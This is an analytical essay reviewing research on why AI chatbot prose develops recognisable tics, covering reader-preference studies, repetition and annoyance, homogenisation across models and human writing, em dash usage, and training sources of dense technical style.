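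*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that experts preferred human writing to prompted AI writing in 82.7% of cases. It seems to describe the same contest with a smaller group of lay judges, so the result isn't independent confirmation. The figure may be higher because the paper counts the majority verdict on each pair.

Trained writers thought the prompted text, which is the kind most users see, was clearly worse than the human passages, while general readers thought it was slightly better. This is good evidence that critics of AI prose have unusual tastes.

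However, the general readers' preference was weak and inconsistent. The study measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when people agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. For the quality of prompted text, kappa was 0.41 among the trained writers and 0.08 among the general readers, so two general readers who saw the same pair agreed barely more often than if they had guessed. They may have had genuinely different tastes, as Chakrabarty and colleagues suppose, or many of them may have read carelessly. Either way, 57% is only a slight lean, but a chat model trained on such judgments with a low β would write as though nearly everyone shared it.

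Other studies suggest that lay readers have no single opinion of AI prose that holds for every kind of text. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) collects several of these studies. In one, ordinary readers ranked AI text above the work of average writers, and in another they ranked it above that of famous poets. Writing students, however, thought it about as good as other students' work. The paper's own analysis suggests that readers fall into two main types. The type that includes most lay readers values accessible text with varied, rich language. But when judging creativity, Tutone's volunteers showed no clear preference for the models' stories, and the people in Laurito's experiment preferred product descriptions written by people.

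Scott Alexander offers an explanation for why trained writers judge the same passages so differently. In an essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, he argues that chat models learn easy tricks that impress untrained readers. He borrows the term "eyeball kick" for a flashy phrase that seems literary for half a second, such as one that joins something abstract to something concrete. He thinks bad taste consists of overusing techniques that are easy to produce and appeal to nearly everyone, until people who have seen them many times find them irritating.

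Alexander doesn't conclude that the experts' taste should take priority. He doubts that people with refined taste get more pleasure from art than others do, since they spend much of their time criticising it. He notes that his small daughter gets more joy from a song about a train than he remembers getting from anything. The same defence applies to chat models. If an ordinary reader enjoys a paragraph about "the weight of unspoken words", it isn't obvious why a novelist's objection should count for more.

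Lay readers' choices measure the immediate appeal of a short passage read once, so they can miss anything that takes time or attention to notice. They still matter commercially and morally, because most people who use chat models are lay readers. Experts judge a passage by the standards of people who have thought hard about prose. Their choices are more consistent and may predict what an attentive reader would come to notice. But experts can also agree because they share an education. All 28 judges came from American creative writing programmes, and they were comparing the models' work with that of their own colleagues. Novelists from elsewhere might agree with one another just as often but prefer different writing.

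### What writers change in AI prose

Choosing between two passages doesn't show which features a reader objects to. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) had professional writers mark and correct the faults in 1,057 paragraphs written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. About four-fifths of the paragraphs were fiction, and the models had been told to avoid clichés and ornamental language.

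Eight writers first edited 200 of these paragraphs and described each problem in their own words. The researchers grouped the descriptions into seven kinds of fault, keeping only those that at least four writers had raised: clichés, unnecessary exposition, purple prose, poor sentence structure, lack of specific detail, awkward wording and inconsistent tense. Eighteen writers then edited the whole collection, known as the LAMP corpus, and made 8,035 changes. Awkward wording accounted for 28% of these changes, sentence structure for 20%, exposition for 18% and clichés for 17%.

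Some of the faults are plainly tics. The word "unspoken" appeared in about 15% of the models' paragraphs. Phrases such as "a mix of" were common in them but rare or absent in the published human paragraphs that the researchers had based the tasks on. One writer complained that things in these texts always seemed to happen when they could simply happen. The three models' texts needed much the same corrections.

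The writers agreed more on the list of faults than on particular cases. When three of them edited the same 50 paragraphs, the passages they marked overlapped with a score of 0.57, where 1 would be complete overlap. The score fell to 0.23 when a match also required naming the same fault. All three objected to numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle", but two called it a cliché and the third called it unnecessary exposition. The overlap in what they marked probably matters more to a developer than the names they gave the faults.

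Twelve of the writers later ranked three versions of each of 200 paragraphs: the model's original, the same model's edit, and another writer's edit. They didn't know which was which, and never saw a paragraph they had worked on. They put the writer's edit first 65% of the time and the unedited original last 60% of the time. The model's edit usually came in between.

These judges had spent weeks removing these same faults, so they were bound to notice them. No lay readers ranked the versions. The study also didn't test edited human drafts, which most editors would expect to improve too, so it doesn't show how much worse the models' drafts are than a person's. But when given examples of writers' corrections, the same models edited the drafts into prose that professionals liked better, which suggests that the default style isn't the best these models can do.

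### Prose without the tics

The fine-tuned passages in the experiment with the 50 authors are a better test of what lay readers like, because fine-tuning on an author's books removed much of the usual chat-model style. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, which also had fewer clichés.

General readers and trained writers disagreed about prompted AI text, but both groups chose fine-tuned AI text more often. General readers chose the fine-tuned text 70% of the time and the prompted text 57% of the time. For trained writers, the figures were 58% and 27%. The fine-tuned text didn't sound like ordinary AI prose, so these results suggest that liking its tics wasn't why general readers chose the prompted text.

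The result shows that a model can lose most of the recognisable style and still appeal to lay readers, so their liking for AI text is poor evidence that they like the habits critics complain about. It doesn't prove that those habits put general readers off, because fine-tuning also taught the model an admired author's rhythms and vocabulary, which could have won votes by themselves. The fine-tuning test also covered only GPT-4o and 30 of the authors, while the figures for prompted text cover three models and all 50.

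The result may not carry over to everyday answers. People don't want a literary style like Han Kang's in instructions for descaling a kettle, and these passages had no headings or bullet points to remove. An equivalent test for chat answers would remove only the overused words and sentence patterns, keep the content and layout the same, and ask ordinary users which version they preferred.

### Knowing or suspecting that a text is by AI

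Complaints about text that people know to be AI-written may exaggerate how much they dislike the prose, because readers who dislike AI may mark a text down for its origin. In experiments from 2024, Porter and Machery had people with no special knowledge of poetry read poems by famous poets and by ChatGPT. The readers tended to rate ChatGPT's poems higher and were more likely to think that a person had written them. But readers gave lower ratings when told that a poem was by AI.

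Hiding the author's name solves only part of this problem, because readers can still recognize AI writing by its style. Trained writers may have rejected the prompted passages because they disliked the tics, or because they recognized from the tics that a machine wrote the passages. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that the higher a prompted passage's Pangram score, the less often trained writers chose it. But Pangram flagged nearly all the prompted AI passages and none of the human ones, so its score did little more than indicate which passages were by AI. The estimated penalty for a high score is almost exactly the same size as the writers' overall preference for human text. The finding therefore can't separate dislike of the style from dislike of its source.

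The fine-tuned passages don't settle this either, but the trained writers can't have had a reliable way of spotting and rejecting all AI text, because they preferred the AI passages once the usual signs had gone. Many evidently hadn't recognised them. Chakrabarty and Dhillon report from interviews afterwards that the writers were less confident in their own judgment after learning that they had preferred AI writing.

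False labels could separate the two explanations. Researchers could label a tic-heavy passage with a person's name for some readers and a model's for others, and do the same with a plain passage. If the tics still lose the passage votes when it carries a person's name, readers dislike the prose itself. The test would work best with readers who haven't yet learned the signs of AI writing, because someone who already connects "delve" with AI may not believe the label.

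## The view that readers tire of repetition, not of the style

In July 2026 an OpenAI employee who posts as roon suggested that language models' writing styles are "basically fine", and that the models' mannerisms annoy people only because they use the models so much. As evidence, roon said that six months earlier nobody had hated Claude's vocabulary and people had preferred it to ChatGPT's, but that they became irritated once everyone in the computer industry was using Claude heavily. roon concluded that a model would need a "superhumanly diverse" way of writing to avoid this.

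The newsletter writer thezvi reprints the post with several responses in *AI #176 Part 1*. AI safety worker Daniel Eth agreed that em dashes, groups of three and "it's not X, it's Y" are fine devices that annoy people only when they are used constantly. The policy writer Dean Ball argued that if you had seen a recent model's output five years ago and believed your future teenage child had written it, you would have thought the child a genius. He concluded that "slop isn't that which is bad—it's that which is common". His sentence uses the "not X, but Y" form and works well enough, which somewhat supports the argument.

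Chase Brower called roon's hypothesis completely untrue, because Brower talks to some people much more often than to Claude and isn't bothered by their mannerisms. thezvi mostly agreed, but accepted that Claude's tics are fine in small quantities. A human writer's style is broader than a model's and differs from other people's. A writer who notices a phrase coming up too often can also use it less, but a model usually can't do this across conversations, since it has no record of how often it used the phrase in other conversations.

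The number of times a reader meets a phrase is the amount they read multiplied by the rate at which the phrase appears. roon emphasises the amount and Brower the rate, so their views are closer than they sound. Someone who reads twenty times as much from a model as from a favourite columnist will meet a phrase twenty times as often if both use it at the same rate. If the model uses it at 6.3 times the columnist's rate, a ratio *Antislop* found for some models' use of "It's not X, it's Y", the reader will meet it 126 times as often.

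roon's example of Claude can't separate the two, because its style may have changed along with its popularity. The poster janus replied that Claude had written quite differently six months earlier, though not in a way that was less likely to annoy people.

Ball's formula is also too simple. Readers rarely complain that novelists keep writing "said", or that every recipe has numbered steps. The devices that annoy them tend to be those that draw attention. Bold type stands out only when most of the text isn't bold, and "not X, but Y" is informative only if readers might have believed X. Constant use makes such devices less useful as well as less fresh.

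### Why paired ratings miss the cost

A rater comparing two answers to one request can notice repetition within an answer. Scott Alexander writes in *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* that flashy phrases grate when they turn up every three sentences, and a rater who sees that can choose the other answer. But the rater can't tell how often the model used the same phrase in its answers to everyone else.

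Suppose an answer with a certain device beats an otherwise equal answer in 55% of comparisons. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the device adds 0.2 points to an answer's score. If the starting model uses it in 20% of its answers, the optimal model at a β of 0.1 will use it in 65%.

Now suppose that a reader enjoys the device as much as the raters did the first time, but 0.02 points less each time after that. The eleventh use is worth nothing to this reader, and later ones are annoying. After n uses, the total value is

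> 0.2n − 0.02 · n(n − 1)/2

The table compares this total with what the reward model would add for the same uses over fifty answers.

| Answers with the device, out of 50 | Points the reward model adds | Total value to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (the starting model) | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 33 (after training) | 6.6 | −4.0 |
| 50 (every answer) | 10.0 | −14.5 |

The starting model was already about as good as possible for this reader, and training made it worse even though the raters judged every pair correctly. The numbers are invented, and real annoyance presumably fades between uses, but any drawback that grows with repetition will cause the same problem.

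The best rate also depends on how much someone reads. This reader would like to see the device ten or eleven times in total, which is about 2% of 500 answers. But a newcomer who reads only five answers is best served by a model that uses the device in every one. A trial with new users could therefore favour a model that heavy users can't stand.

Raters also read many answers, so they may get tired of a device too. This may be why participants in Juzek and Ward's experiment chose the word-heavy version less often when it contained "nuanced". But tired raters wouldn't solve the problem, because a reward model scores one answer to one request. It can learn that a device is good or bad, but not that it is good about one time in five. If the device won only 45% of comparisons, the same training would cut its use from 20% to about 3%. Another phrase might then take its place, which would fit the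 way tics change between generations of models, though this is only a guess.

To measure how much repetition lowers ratings, a developer would need each person to judge many answers to different requests. One group could read fifty answers with the device in five of them, and a second group the same answers with the device in forty. Both groups would then rate the same final answer, along with a third group that had read none of the others. The effect of repetition would be how much lower the first two groups rated it than the third. The content would have to stay the same throughout, because otherwise readers might be tiring of the subject.

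Training on such ratings would be harder than using them to measure how much repetition bothers readers. One judgment of fifty answers contains much less information than fifty separate judgments, and doesn't show which answer lowered the rating. A developer could instead keep the ordinary score for each answer and subtract a small penalty for every pair of answers that share the device. The number of such pairs is n(n − 1)/2, as in the formula above. Somebody would still have to find out how large the penalty should be and which kinds of repetition readers mind.

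### Sameness within and between models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), the study that asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, suggests that switching models wouldn't help a tired reader much, because they don't write very differently from one another. The researchers collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot. They chose 100 of these and had each model answer every one fifty times, with settings that allow a good deal of randomness.

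They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, and measured how similar the embeddings were. A score of 1 means two embeddings point in exactly the same direction. In 79% of cases, a model's fifty answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the models. The fifty most similar answers to a request, drawn from the whole pool, came from about eight models on average.

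Some answers shared whole phrases. Asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models gave the same motto for a social media page about success: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself".

These similarity scores are hard to interpret without a good baseline. Jiang's team compared them with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which fall between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same question will be more alike than that. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead used pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted answers by idea.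 In the original study, 61% of pairs scored that high, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models do repeat themselves, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question.

The reanalysis also corrects the well-known result that answers about time fall into two groups, rivers and weavers. Rivers were even more dominant than that suggests, appearing in 90.2% of the answers that Jiang's team shared from 43 models, while only 3.3% used anything to do with weaving. In new answers from fifteen more recent models, 80.5% used a river, 18.4% a sculptor, 16.4% a pickpocket and 13.6% a weaver, with a long tail of rarer images such as trains and glaciers. Some of these answers offered several images. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

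Neither study shows whether people would give more varied answers. They might not, since people have compared time to a river since ancient times. Schaeffer's team tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of them and didn't use the results.

This evidence doesn't directly explain why one person gets tired of a chat model. Most people don't ask for fifty metaphors about time, and the similarity scores barely reflect style across different subjects. For answers about unrelated things, the median similarity was 0.111 when they came from the same model and 0.109 when they came from different models. A model could use "not just X, but Y" in every answer without changing that number much.

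The sameness matters more to people who receive many answers to one request, such as a teacher marking thirty essays on the same question. It can also show up in everyday messages. For TWiT's *Here's Why AI Sounds So Generic* (2026), Mikah Sargent asked GPT-6 in five fresh chats to write a text cancelling dinner with a friend called Sam. Two of the five texts were identical, so two friends who used GPT-6 to cancel on Sam could well send the same message.

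### Meeting the style in other people's writing

A reader can stop using chat models and still come across their prose in emails, essays and news articles. A model may have written the whole text or improved a person's draft at their request. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) studied both kinds of text in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, using a set of more than 880,000 texts. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the work in August 2026.

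In one experiment, researchers had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit texts and 1,000 scientific abstracts, all written by people before ChatGPT's release. The instructions were neutral, such as to rephrase the text or correct its grammar. The rewrites mostly kept the original meaning. Across all the texts the team had models rewrite, 87% of the similarity scores between original and rewrite were above 0.95. But the rewrites varied less in complexity than the originals. According to the paper's summary, the variance fell by 21–50%. Variance is a squared measure, so the typical distance from the average fell by about 11–29%.

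For the instructions to rephrase and to correct grammar, the paper reports results for twelve combinations of model, instruction and type of text. Variance fell in eleven of them, by 16% to 51%, though one of those falls could be due to chance. In the twelfth, where Llama 3 corrected the grammar of scientific abstracts, variance rose by 23%. All three models are now old, and newer ones may edit more lightly or more heavily.

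Published writing has changed in the same direction. Sourati's team tracked the monthly variance in Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts from 2018 onwards. Variance in the abstracts was already falling before ChatGPT's release and fell faster afterwards, so ChatGPT can't be the only cause there. It had been rising slightly in local news and had no clear trend in Reddit stories, but it fell in both after the release. The team also tested whether the share of text that a detector attributed to AI predicted later falls in variance. It did for Reddit and the abstracts, but not for local news. The Reddit result is fragile because the test estimates about forty coefficients from 63 months of data.

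The study measured complexity, so it doesn't show that edited texts gain more tics such as contrast formulas or groups of three. But it does show how a model's habits could reach people who never use one. Suppose a certain phrase appears in 10% of human texts and 65% of texts edited by a model. If writers start sending 40% of their texts through the model, someone who reads 50 texts a week will see the phrase in 16 of them on average, up from 5. Pew Research Center found that AI-typical words more than doubled on the web between 2023 and 2026, which suggests that readers' exposure has grown.

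Editing also removes some of the individuality from people's writing. Sourati and colleagues trained programs to predict writers' traits, such as age, gender and personality, from their texts. On rewritten texts, the programs' accuracy scores fell by about six percentage points on average. For age group, the score dropped from 0.351 to 0.260, barely above the 0.244 expected by chance. This may help explain Brower's patience with human mannerisms, since a friend's favourite phrase is particular to that friend, while a model's can turn up in anyone's messages.

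### Does liking fall with exposure?

The repetition view predicts that a reader will like a style less after reading more of it. No published experiment seems to have tested this for AI prose. Studies usually ask people to judge individual texts, and readers often like them. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), for example, 67% of preference ratings favoured the model's story over a human one. This result is consistent with roon's view, but also with readers liking the style and continuing to like it.

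The closest experiment, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), concerns warmth. Over a month, 1,996 people talked with AI models and rated how engaging and likeable the models were after each conversation. Models that behaved as though they wanted a relationship were more appealing at first, but the appeal declined with exposure. Emotional conversations were also more appealing at first, but their advantage shrank by about 0.2 points per session on a 100-point scale, or roughly four points over the nineteen conversations an average participant rated. So people can tire of a manner they liked at first, though here the change was small. A friendly manner is also quite different from a sentence pattern, which people might tire of much faster or not at all.

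The only evidence about prose itself comes from personal accounts. Willison (2025) quotes Thane Ruthenis, who at first enjoyed reading summaries from Deep Research, an AI tool, because they seemed so dense and intelligent. Ruthenis then decided most of them were "just AI slop underneath", learned to recognise the style, and stopped enjoying it.

Ruthenis had learned that the style was a sign of poor content, which isn't quite the same as being bored by it. After that, a single phrase may be enough to put a reader off. A few months away from chat models should make the style pleasant again if people are only bored, but a break won't help much if they have learned to distrust it, and neither will making the tics somewhat rarer. Researchers could test this by having heavy users stop for a while and then rate the same kinds of answers again.

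### Where the repetition view and the feedback explanation meet

Heavy use can explain why people get annoyed, but not why a model uses a phrase several times as often as people do. Training feedback can explain that, even if the raters have good taste. In the worked example, the raters judged every pair correctly, and the damage came from turning a preference about one answer into a rule for all of them. The blogger Sean Goedecke combines the two views. He thinks a little of the punchy style is good and overuse is grating, and his guesses about where it comes from include human raters who like "punched-up responses".

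Evidence also suggests that answers become too alike because reward models give different scores to answers that people value equally. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgments, with 25 people judging each answer or pair. Reward models' scores matched people's average ratings less well when the answers were of similar quality. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because differences between the average ratings of nearly equal answers are mostly noise. But training magnifies differences in score even when they are meaningless.

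The two views imply different remedies. If raters choose badly because they are hurried or easily impressed, a company can hire better ones and give them more time. If the problem is repetition, even a careful novelist comparing two answers would miss it, so the company would have to reward variety across many answers.

But repetition alone can't explain some of the complaints. In the experiment by Bharadwaj's team, people rejected padding and jargon when comparing just two answers at a time. Peng's team examined models' uses of the Mandarin "not X, but Y" in context and found more than half unnecessary, so using the formula less often would help only if the model dropped those.

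## The view that other parts of training produce the style

Two rival explanations do not involve raters. The first is that chat models imitate textbooks and manuals because people keep asking them for what those books contain. This would mainly explain the headings, lists and formal phrases. The second is that developers reward correct and short answers when they train models on mathematics and code, regardless of how the prose reads. This would explain a newer complaint, that models' prose has become dense and hard to follow.

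### Context shift

In Mahapatra's account of context shift, the model has correctly learned how often people use headings in each kind of text, and its use of them looks odd only because it nearly always writes explanations. Suppose explanatory documents make up 2% of a text collection and contain ten headings per 1,000 words, while everything else contains 0.2. The whole collection averages about 0.4. A base model, which no rater has rewarded for using headings, would use them at 25 times the average rate if it imitated explanatory text perfectly.

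Mahapatra adds a second mechanism to explain why some features grow more than others. A bullet point makes the next few lines predictable because another bullet usually follows, while a semicolon doesn't constrain what comes next. A model that starts a list therefore tends to continue it, and Mahapatra calls such formats absorbing states.

Human lists continue too, so a model that had learned people's habits exactly would write lists of normal length. But a sampling temperature below 1 makes likely continuations even likelier than the model learned, and Mahapatra's experiments used 0.7. As a rough illustration, if each bullet is followed by a choice between adding another and stopping, and people add another 80% of the time, their lists average five items. At a temperature of 0.7, the 80% becomes about 88% and the average list grows to eight items, with the extra three caused by the temperature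 rather than by the text collection or the raters.

### Four pairs of models

Mahapatra's study covers thirteen existing models and four small ones trained for the study. Each of the thirteen wrote 1,000 texts in response to fifteen requests for analysis or discussion of subjects such as remote work and cryptocurrency. On average, about 20 of the 24 features differed by more than 10% from their rate in the baseline text collection.

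The study included base versions of four of the assistant models. The table shows each version's rate divided by the baseline, averaged over the 24 features.

| Model | Base version | Assistant version | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | +138% | 0.46 |

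Every p-value is above 0.25, so Mahapatra concludes that alignment training (the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant) doesn't cause the style and that fine-tuning can't fix it.

The base models' figures support part of this, since all four already used the features several times as often as the collection did. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used "delve into" at 178 times the baseline rate, and at least twice as often as the assistant version. This is hard to reconcile with Juzek and Ward's comparison of Llama 3.2 models, in which overused words mostly became common after the base stage. One possible reason is that Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024, when the web already contained a good deal of ChatGPT's writing. If so, the base model learned a style that feedback may have produced in another company's model.

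The p-values don't support the conclusion, though. A high p-value means that a test didn't detect a difference, not that there is none. Here the average rose in three of the four pairs, once thirteenfold. Treating the pairs as a sample and using the logarithms of the changes gives a typical increase of about 2.9 times, with a 95% interval from a halving to a seventeenfold increase. These results are compatible with later training either having no effect or tripling the style. With only four pairs, a simple test that counts rises and falls would have given a p-value of 0.125 even if the average had risen in all of them.

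Mahapatra reports a p-value for each pair but doesn't name the test. The test presumably compares the 24 ratios of one version with those of the other. The ratios are so uneven that one feature can outweigh all the others. In OLMo's assistant version, headings contribute 87 of the 104.6.

That figure comes mostly from the baseline. Mahapatra compared OLMo with Dolma, the collection its developer trained it on, where markdown headings appear only 0.42 times per million tokens. OLMo's assistant version used them 2,097 times as often, which is still only about one heading per answer. Most of the other models were compared with the Pile, another public collection, and against that baseline OLMo's increase would be 2.6 times. The largest rise in the table is therefore largely an artefact, and discounting it helps Mahapatra's case a little. Semicolons are six times as frequent in the Pile as in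 Dolma, probably because the Pile includes a lot of program code, and this makes every model seem to avoid them. The Mistral models also aren't a matched pair, because the base model is version 0.3 and the assistant is version 0.2.

A proper test of context shift would vary the context. All fifteen of Mahapatra's requests call for exposition, so they don't test whether the same models write normal stories and emails. Reinhart and colleagues' matched passages are closer to a proper test, and GPT-4o still greatly overused words such as "tapestry" in them. Context shift can't explain that overuse, though it may well explain much of the excess of headings and lists.

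Mahapatra trained four models with 410 million parameters each on text alone, three of them with a bonus for spreading their predictions over more words, which Mahapatra proposes as a remedy. The model without the bonus used no headings and almost no bullet points when it answered the same requests. This is another difficulty for the view, because the model should have produced the format if mixed text plus a request for an explanation were enough. It may have been too small, though, to recognise what kind of text the requests called for. The remedy also looks doubtful, because the largest bonus made the model's text far more varied but raised its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts real text) from 48 to 787.

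### Em dashes and markdown

In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) proposes that chat models' em dash habit comes from imitating markdown. Much of the well-organised text on the web, including software documentation and question-and-answer sites, is written in markdown, where hyphens mark list items and rows of hyphens divide sections. On this theory, a model trained on such text learns to separate units of text with dashes. When a user asks for plain prose, the model drops its headings and bullets but keeps the em dash because it is also ordinary punctuation. Freeburg acknowledges that the em dash isn't part of markdown's syntax, but proposes that a general habit of dividing text with dashes carries over into prose.

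To test this, Freeburg asked twelve models from five companies for 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics, first without restrictions and then with an instruction to write flowing paragraphs and use no markdown. The instruction removed nearly all the headings, lists and bold type, but its effect on em dashes varied by model. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 10.62 to 9.10 per 1,000 words, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 9.09 to 0.19. Two Llama models used no em dashes in either condition.

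Freeburg then gave four of the models a third instruction that also forbade em dashes. The figures are em dashes per 1,000 words, from a new set of essays.

| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
| Markdown forbidden | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Em dashes forbidden too | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

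Freeburg asked GPT-4.1 for 5,000-word essays and explicitly banned em dashes, but it still used 6.97 per 1,000 words. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.23 and ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so GPT-4.1's rate was within the human range. But no careful human writer would use dozens of em dashes after being told to use none.

The survival of em dashes under the markdown ban is weaker evidence than it looks, because the instruction didn't mention them. A model could follow it and keep using em dashes, just as it would keep using commas. Freeburg argues that other marks of educated prose, such as semicolons, don't persist in the same way, but the experiment counted only em dashes and markdown formatting. Claude's result is more surprising. The ban removed 98% of its em dashes, which suggests that Claude, at least, treats them as a kind of formatting.

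The theory also predicts that models that use more markdown should use more em dashes. Across Freeburg's twelve models, the correlation between the two is about 0.57, which gives the theory some support, though several of the models come from the same company and so aren't independent. There are also clear exceptions, such as Claude Opus 4.6, which used hardly any markdown even when markdown was allowed but had the second-highest rate of em dashes.

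Freeburg proposes that the text collection gives models a slight tendency to use em dashes, which later training strengthens in some companies' models and removes in others'. All twelve models presumably learned from plenty of markdown, yet their em dash rates run from zero to more than ten. In the one family where Freeburg could compare versions, the base model of Llama 3.1 8B used four em dashes in 8,186 words and the assistant version used none. Freeburg admits that the explanation is hard to refute because it fits both high and low rates. A real test would be a model trained almost entirely on books or transcribed speech, which should use few em dashes even as a base model.

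Sean Goedecke suggests a different source within the same collection, digitised books from the nineteenth century, when em dashes were most popular. This and the markdown theory could both be true, but they share the problem of explaining why models trained on similar books punctuate so differently.

The rate of em dashes can change quickly between models. According to *AI写作特征减少* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Arena compared the answers of two successive Claude models and found that em dashes fell from 15.2 per 1,000 words in Opus 5 to 0.8 in Opus 5.5. Franzen (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, reports a similar drop from a study by the marketing firm Graphite. Anthropic could have changed the text collection between the two models, but later training seems much more likely to have caused the drop. Freeburg also cites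 a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledging that the company had adjusted ChatGPT's use of em dashes in response to users' preferences. If so, preference directly affected the use of em dashes in at least one company's model.

Graphite's study also gives reason not to treat the em dash as a measure of the whole style. It compared articles by ten models with human articles on 9,974 matched topics and found 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns that Opus 5.5 used at least twice as often as people did. The overall difference in word choice between Opus 5.5 and people was only 19% smaller than it was for Opus 5.

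The timing of the rise in em dashes in human-authored papers is a further but weak clue. *em—ergence of the em—dash* (Czuma, 2026) examined the Discussion sections of 69,632 papers on medRxiv, where medical researchers post work before publication. The share with at least one em dash stayed near 4% through 2023, then reached 8.0% in 2024 and 20.3% in 2025. If the earliest version of ChatGPT had used em dashes as often as GPT-4.1, one might expect the share to have risen in 2023. But researchers were also only beginning to use chat models then, and Czuma's data can't show whether the later rise came from newer models or from more researchers using them.

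### Why two counts of em dashes disagree

Mahapatra found that models use few em dashes, which conflicts with Freeburg's figures. The choice of models explains part of the conflict, since four of Mahapatra's thirteen are Llama models, which Freeburg found use em dashes rarely or never.

The choice of human text does not explain Mahapatra's low ratios. The Pile has about 0.38 em dashes per 1,000 tokens, far fewer than the 3.23 per 1,000 words in Freeburg's essays. Dividing by a smaller baseline should produce higher ratios, so the low ones must come from low em dash counts in the models' own texts.

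Some models appear in both studies, so their results can be compared directly. GPT-4o Mini had the highest ratio in Mahapatra's study, 1.29 times the baseline, or about half an em dash per 1,000 tokens. Freeburg counted 4.16 per 1,000 words in the same model. Claude 3.5 Haiku can't have had a higher rate than GPT-4o Mini in Mahapatra's study, but Freeburg counted 7.51 per 1,000 words, at least fifteen times Mahapatra's rate. Counting by tokens instead of words changes the rate by perhaps only a third.

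The counts may differ partly because the requests did. Many of Mahapatra's requests were for an analysis, which encourages headings and bullets, while Freeburg's were for an essay, which has more running prose where dashes can appear. But a fifteenfold gap seems too large for this to explain, so one of the counts may be wrong. Freeburg's is more believable because Arena also found a high rate in a later Claude model.

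### Rewards for correct answers

The other rival explanation is that verifiable rewards cause the style. These rewards are also training feedback, so if they do cause it, feedback is still the cause in a broad sense. But they involve no human preference, so hiring better raters would not change their effect.

By 2026, users of coding assistants had a name, "Claudish", for the prose that these rewards are supposed to produce. The University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts* describes it as the compressed English of Claude Code and similar tools, full of borrowed technical terms such as "load-bearing" and "gated on". Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist who built a translator for Claudish, notes that each of these terms already existed in some technical field. Few readers know all the fields, so a short sentence that combines several terms can be very hard to follow.

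In September 2026, Jackson Kernion, an Anthropic engineer who works on Claude's fine-tuning, attributed the worse writing of the models after Claude Opus 4.6 to their training. According to the summary in IT之家's *Anthropic工程师解释为何Claude写作变差* (2026), Anthropic had concentrated on mathematics and code, and had trained the models heavily on writing technical explanations for other AI models. A language model can keep track of far more text at once than a person can, so an explanation written for one may be much too dense for people. Kernion thinks that the more a company trains on mathematics and code, the more it must also reward explanations that people find easy to read. He considers Opus 5.5 better balanced, but doesn't claim that it writes better than Opus 4.6.

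This account comes from someone who knows how the models were trained, so it carries more weight than outsiders' guesses. However, it gives two different causes for the style. One is checking answers to mathematics problems, which doesn't take style into account. The other is rewarding text that another model understands easily, which directly favours a particular style. Anthropic hasn't published an experiment that separates their effects.

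### Six features that make sentences hard to read

In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) tested whether this complaint is justified. They chose six kinds of feature that reading experiments have linked to difficulty. Most of these features also save words.

| Feature | Example | Why it slows readers |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word sequences | "reader-patience budget" | The next word is hard to predict |
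| Long dependencies | A subject ten words before its verb | The reader has to hold the subject in memory |
| Object relative clauses, especially without "that" | "the job you hate" | A new subject arrives without warning |
| Stacks of three or more nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | It is unclear which nouns belong together |
| Nouns used as verbs | "calendar it" | The reader first takes the word for a noun |
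| Lifeless subjects with verbs for living things | A function "swallows" an error | Readers expect a living subject |

The researchers collected text from 14 models in three settings. Twelve models held conversations on ten everyday topics, with another model playing the user. Nine looked for bugs in five public software projects and discussed the fixes. All 14 wrote essays for seven school assignments, and the researchers could compare these essays with 2,934 highly graded ones by American students.

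All nine of the newest models used rare word sequences more often than the students did, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs for living things. In conversation, most also used longer grammatical dependencies, more stacked nouns and more relative clauses without "that" than film subtitles do. Both standards are rather easy to exceed, since film dialogue is simpler than most writing and the students were aged roughly 11 to 18. Adult professionals would also use word pairs that teenagers don't.

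Clark's team therefore added a control that doesn't depend on human samples. They used a translation program to turn every sentence into Japanese and back into English, which roughly keeps the meaning but replaces the wording. If "calendar it" comes back as "put it in your calendar", a plainer wording was available and the model didn't use it. If a feature becomes much rarer after translation, the subject matter didn't require it.

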